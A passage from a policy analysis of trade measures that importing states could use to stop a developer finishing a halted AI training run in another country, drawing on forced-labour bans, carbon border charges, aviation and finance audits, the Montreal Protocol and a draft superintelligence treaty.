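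It is harder to know how much illegal fishing stopped. Pew, which campaigned for strict use of the cards, reports that fishermen in Ghana were catching more than they had in 25 years. But the EU gave Ghana a second yellow card in 2021, so reform there had not lasted.

In the terms of the model, Thailand had a high *F*. Its boats could go on fishing legally and keep their European customers, while the government had to pay for inspectors and new rules. Thailand faced a similar choice when it modified its trawlers to meet American conditions for shrimp imports, though Malaysia refused to do the same. So did China when it opened its auditors' files to keep its companies listed in the United States. B's offer to C would be less attractive, because C would have to give up the AI model, or at least accept another state's conditions for finishing it, in return for only the right to sell that model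 in B.

The American law on forced labour has a less encouraging record. Murphy and Tate's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (CSIS, 2025) found that forced labour in Xinjiang was still "widespread and systematic" after the law had applied for three years. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *China’s Solar Industry Redesigned Itself Around U.S. Forced Labor Law* reports that nearly half the companies whose shipments were refused entry in 2025 redirected them elsewhere. Xinjiang's direct exports to Canada, Britain and the EU were 465 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2021.

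That foundation campaigns against the Chinese government, and its export figures don't prove diversion on their own. Xinjiang's total exports more than tripled after the law took effect, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. But the figures show that the region's exporters found other customers. CSIS concludes that other governments need to coordinate their response and that the United States should perhaps reconsider allowing re-export. The Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* adds that some exporters send goods through third countries and that Chinese trading platforms withhold the data that would expose them.

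Solar panels are expensive to ship to a second market, but a developer in C whose model is barred from B could offer it to customers elsewhere by changing a setting, at no extra supply cost. This would make up for the lost sales in B only if the developer wouldn't otherwise have served those customers, so diversion doesn't cancel the effect of the bar. Still, *s* should count only the profit the developer can't replace.

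The EU's carbon charge gives foreign governments a cleverer incentive to price carbon themselves. In the earlier example of steel from China, a Chinese carbon price cut the EU charge by €20 a tonne. The exporter pays the same total, but China's treasury may collect the €20 that would otherwise have gone to Europe. A domestic carbon price therefore costs exporters little or nothing on steel sold to the EU, although it raises costs on steel sold elsewhere.

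Several governments have moved in that direction. Turkey, which sends more than 40 per cent of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading, and its ministers openly gave the EU charge as a reason. In March 2025 China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, three of the materials that the EU charges for. The Chinese case is weaker evidence, because officials had named those industries for inclusion years before the EU proposed its charge. European pressure may have affected the timing of the extension more than the decision to make it.

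B has no equivalent of the €20. It could offer C something else, such as access to chips or a share in a supervised project, but then C would be responding to a bargain that included more than market access.

### What the bar would cost B

B also loses something when it excludes a model, and the better the model, the greater the loss. *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools* (Kroet, 2025) reports that European consumer and civil society groups thought Europeans were missing nothing important because of past delays. That was a reasonable view of search summaries. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), however, GovAI researcher John Lidiard says regulators should consider the risk of delayed access when they write their rules. The EU has never had to go without a leading model for a year, so B can learn little from either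 view about what that would be like.

The loss would be most serious in computer security. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that when a country is cut off from the best models, its companies become less productive and its defenders fall behind attackers who still have access. If A stopped the run because the model was becoming good at breaking into networks, B's bar would keep B's banks and hospitals from using it to find their own weaknesses, while criminals elsewhere would still have it. B could reduce this problem by licensing the model to a few approved defenders.

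Businesses briefly lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the company to withdraw them from all its customers. Those that had built the models into their work had to stop partway through. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June the department exempted its trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 1 July foreigners regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

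In that case a producing state withheld models from its allies, the reverse of a market bar, but it still bears on B's prospects. Anthropic gave up every customer for its two best models within hours because its own government could punish it directly. No importing state has come close to that result, and B shouldn't expect to, because it can offer or refuse only its own customers. The episode also showed how dependent most importing states are. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier models. If B has no strong developer of its own, excluding one foreign supplier is practical only while others are willing to serve it.

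Customers may become less dependent on a supplier if they prepare for the next interruption. CEPA reports that European and Asian customers began looking for steadier suppliers after the June order, including Chinese makers of open models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny it access to GPS. Bars could similarly make developers less dependent on B's market. A developer that expects B to exclude it again will look for customers elsewhere, which lowers *s* for the next dispute.

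C may also retaliate, possibly outside the courts. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions in 2012, Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for dozens of its long-haul aircraft in protest. Later that year, the EU suspended the measure for flights to and from other continents. C could similarly target an industry B cares about, or stop its other developers from serving B.

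A state that bars a foreign developer might face retaliation if the developer comes from a powerful country, as American pressure on the EU shows. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, among them SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner behind the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. A threat to withhold chips would be especially effective against a state that had just given up a foreign model and needed to build its own.

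The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules in July 2026, but American pressure was at most part of the reason. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European businesses had also asked for more time. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) had warned in January that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter.

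If B loses credibility, *p* falls. Suppose the developer has no internal use for the model and thinks there is an even chance that B and its allies will give way under pressure. Even if the bar could fail in no other way, B and its allies would need more than 80 per cent of the world market to make the developer stop.

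## Certifying countries instead of models

Barring the relocated model puts pressure on its developer, but C's government has the power to stop the run. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting the pressure on governments instead. States would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify whole countries and leave each country's regulator to supervise companies. Members would restrict their trade in AI with countries that lack a certificate.

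### What the organisation would check

The IAIO would draw up minimum safety standards with national regulators and companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one set of standards, which would require countries to issue three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer needs a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations, for example 10^24. It must describe the data, the training method and the hardware to its regulator in advance.
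- **Companies.** A firm that trains such models needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security and its record of following the rules.
- **Data centres.** A site with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips needs a licence, and may not supply computing power to unlicensed firms or projects.

The relocated run uses 10^27 operations, a thousand times the suggested threshold, so it would need all three. But C's regulator could examine the run, disagree with A and issue them. To help B, the standards would need a further rule, for instance that if one member has halted a run, no other member may license it until an IAIO panel has reviewed the reasons for the halt.

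National regulators would inspect developers, because states with leading developers are unlikely to let international officials study those companies' methods. A country that can't afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so the IAIO would have no authority over the run if C's government finished it for its own armed forces.

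### Trade rules in domestic law

In the basic version, the IAIO announces which countries it has certified and each member decides how to respond. Trager and colleagues recommend that members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They also suggest that members stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, since exporting states may have other reasons to refuse.

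In the strong version, a country has to enact both restrictions, after a period of notice, to get or keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues think this would ease a familiar problem with sanctions. Punishing a violator hurts a government politically, so each would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, they take effect as soon as the IAIO withdraws C's certificate. A government that wanted to spare C would have to change its own law and risk its certificate, or persuade the other members to change the international rules.

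This is also why they expect countries to join. Each new member closes another market to outsiders, so staying out costs more as the membership grows. They cite research which found that treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. But the strong version would be harder to launch, and if one very large market left, others could follow.

The strong version would also reduce how much B has to investigate. Suppose a company in a fourth country, D, designs a car with the help of a model trained in C. Under the basic version, B has to find out which model the designers used. Under the strong version, D must keep C's models out of its market to stay certified, so B can reasonably presume that D's cars comply. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, because an engineer in D can still access a model in C over the internet.

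### Aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal follows three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. The audits cover the state's legislation and practical matters such as licensing and how officials resolve safety problems. ICAO publishes the results but can't ground an airline. Governments do that, and the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards.

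In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The restrictions lasted until September 2023. The agency had assessed Mexico's regulator rather than its airlines, so the restrictions applied to every Mexican airline, however careful it was.

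A country that fails an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. Trager and colleagues point out that the number of airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must account for much of the decline, so the figures are weak evidence of the audits' effect.

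Shipping has long had a problem like B's, because owners who dislike one country's rules can register their ships in another. The International Maritime Organization, also a UN agency, audits whether states apply its standards, and again leaves the penalties to governments. Ports may inspect, delay, detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. But port inspectors can check an individual ship more easily than B's inspectors could check a model, so a sound ship from a badly run registry may be delayed a day but still unload.

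The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, covers money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its evaluators check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and its results against 11 practical outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list" and be monitored more closely while it carries out an agreed plan. The worst cases go on the "black list", and the task force then asks governments to make their banks apply extra checks or to take stronger countermeasures.

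The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors treat it as a warning. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They accept that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself fell. The IAIO could have the same trouble if countries pass model laws on AI that make little difference to what their developers do.

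### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol went further by including trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The first version covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and solvents, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Without the trade restrictions, a manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the treaty and kept exporting, and the chemicals would have done the same damage because they harm the ozone layer wherever they escape.

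The trade rules had two aims, to discourage such moves and to get as many countries as possible to join. Brack, who studied the negotiations, reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which had mattered more. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the rules as the members later amended them. For the original eight chemicals, there were four steps:

1. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members.
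2. From January 1993, members had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members.
3. Members had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. A member that formally objected to the list did not have to apply it.
4. By January 1994, members had to decide whether they could also ban or restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.

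The original wording, which UNEP also publishes, applied the export ban only to developing countries. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that richer exporters faced a less direct penalty. The Protocol limits each country's consumption, which it calculates as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, exporters could no longer subtract what they sold to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member therefore counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 70, which gave it a reason to persuade its customer to join.

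Under Article 4, members must also discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and refuse new subsidies for such exports. But they may trade with a country that hasn't joined if a meeting of the members finds, from data the country has submitted, that it fully complies with the controls.

The fourth step concerned goods like electronic circuit boards, which manufacturers often cleaned with a CFC solvent. In November 1993 the members decided, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, that a ban on such goods was not feasible "at this stage", and asked their technical panel to review the question regularly. The decision gives no reasons, but a ban would have been hard to enforce, because a clean board shows hardly any sign of how it was cleaned and boards go into everything from radios to aircraft.

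Membership grew quickly. The OECD counted 163 countries by 1997, and the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* records that every country had joined by 2009. The trade rules probably helped, but members also offered developing countries a ten-year delay and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. With substitutes, a country that joined could keep making refrigerators, whereas the developer in C may have nothing nearly as valuable to sell in place of the relocated model.

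### Goods made with AI

Trager and colleagues propose that states ban the import of a product unless any AI involved in developing it was trained in a certified country. The ban would cover the kind of goods that the Protocol's members could not find a way to restrict.

| Category in the Protocol | Example | AI equivalent | What the Protocol's members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The substance itself | A cylinder of CFCs | Model weights, or paid access to a model | Banned trade with non-members |
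| A product containing it | A refrigerator | A program that runs the model | Banned imports from non-members |
| A product made with it | A circuit board cleaned with CFC solvent | An accounting program that the model wrote | Found a ban unfeasible |

AI use would be harder to trace than the use of CFC solvents, because almost any firm might use a model to write code, draft a contract or plan a delivery route, while only some industries cleaned parts with CFCs. Developers keep records of their customers' use, but in this case the records are in C. The IAIO's members would do better to start with models and the products that run them.

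That would leave a gap if the developer kept its model private and sold drug designs or finished software. Members could partly close it by barring such products when the seller is an AI developer in an uncertified country. Officials would then need to identify only the seller. The developer could still sell through a company in D, so D's regulator would have to watch for firms that suddenly produce far more than their staff could.

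### If state C loses its certificate

Suppose A, B and C are all members, the standards include the rule about halted runs, and C lets the developer finish the run anyway. The IAIO withdraws C's certificate, and the other members stop admitting models trained in C.

B can ask for a licence number from a certified country and refuse any large model without one, so it no longer has to compare the model's weights with A's checkpoint. This also covers a model that the developer retrained from scratch in C, which a comparison of weights would miss. A developer that claimed to have trained the model in D would need D's regulator to confirm it. Some tracing would still be necessary, because a firm in D could fine-tune the model from C and present the result as its own. D's regulator would have to ask each applicant which weights it started from.

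The main cost falls on other companies in C. A firm there that makes a translation model loses its customers abroad because of a decision it had no part in. The scheme is meant to use the threat of such losses to discourage C from allowing the run. Suppose, using invented figures, that C's AI firms earn 200 a year from exports, 60 per cent of it from IAIO members, and that hosting the run would bring C 30 a year in wages, rent and taxes. By allowing the run, C would put 120 a year at risk to gain 30, and its own AI industry would lobby against it.

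If C has large data centres but few AI exports, it has little to lose from the import ban. The export ban might worry it more, because data centres need new chips every few years. But the developer can finish the run in 46 days on chips already in C, so the threat works only if C's government thinks about the years after the run.

The IAIO would also have to act unusually fast. Audits of whole countries take months or years. Governments can move sooner in an emergency. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh within days of a Russian airliner's crash. Members could agree in advance to immediately suspend any country that hosts a halted run, and to hold a hearing afterwards.

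Trade law also poses a difficulty, because the first shrimp ruling faulted the United States for turning away shrimp caught by careful trawlers from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues expect internationally agreed standards to make the restrictions easier to justify, which seems right, but an innocent firm in C would still have a grievance. The IAIO could exempt companies that let its inspectors verify their models. Trager and colleagues mention a similar option, in which trade would depend on inspections of individual firms, but worry that it would look extraterritorial and make certificates less valuable. An exemption would also weaken the pressure on C, because exempt companies would have less reason to complain to their government.

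### Trade measures in a treaty to halt AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would let an international body pause training runs, has different trade rules. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban all training above 10^24 operations, with a few exceptions for uses such as medicine. The relocated run would therefore be illegal in any member state, whether or not A had halted it.

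Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips, or the factories that make them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets the trade rules that put this into practice. Members may normally sell chips to one another, and an international body tracks the sales. Sales to non-members face a "presumption of denial", and even ordinary advanced chips require authorisation. The treaty's Executive Council must unanimously approve sales of chip-making equipment between members, because a country could join, build up its factories and leave. According to the commentary, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models online.

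These articles withhold what outsiders want to buy, which gives them an advantage over import bans if the developer in C wants the model only for its own use. They also need fewer countries to take part. According to the draft's commentary, one Taiwanese company makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. However, China is building its own supply chain, and a ban on new sales doesn't affect the chips C already has.

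Articles XI and XII deal with violations. If a member breaks the rules, the Council can demand extra monitoring, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII lists measures that can be used against both members and non-members: trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the data centre.

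The draft thus treats trade restrictions as a step before force, which suggests that its drafters do not expect trade restrictions alone to stop a determined state. The legal basis for using force is weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. If C had never joined the treaty, it would not have given up any rights under it.

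### Who would join

An import ban by a few small countries would hardly matter to C. The developer's decision in the earlier example did not change until the barring states had more than 40 per cent of the market. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin and expand later, and that its members would trust one another with more information. The Montreal Protocol dealt with the problem of small membership by taking effect only once at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. An AI agreement could set a similar minimum for its import ban, so that no country closed its market alone.

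Poorer countries have reason to be wary. The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 members, but its lists affect some 160 other countries and territories, most of which take part only through regional bodies. In 2024 it changed its criteria to list fewer of the poorest countries. The IAIO's offer to monitor firms free or cheaply would help with costs, as the Protocol's fund did, but it would not settle who writes the standards. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, to keep those states in the organisation. The rules for countries that only buy AI would then be written mostly by the states that produce it.

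So far the largest states have not agreed on a common certifying body. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although it was not binding, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in China. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) notes that the United States was not among them. It also reports that in September G20 ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies, but the statement favoured innovation and did not create a certifying body.

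The IAIO could copy the Protocol's exemption and admit AI from any non-member that met its standards and let auditors verify that it did. That might suit a government that objects more to joining an international organisation than to the rules. If the United States and China each backed a separate certifying body, those bodies could recognise each other's certificates for a short list of shared rules, such as the one on halted runs.

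None of this would help much if the host state were the United States or China. Most countries depend on American or Chinese models, and members that decertified either country would have to stop buying its models, so they would probably look for a reason not to decertify it. A developer that wanted to move a halted training run would then do best to choose one of those two countries.
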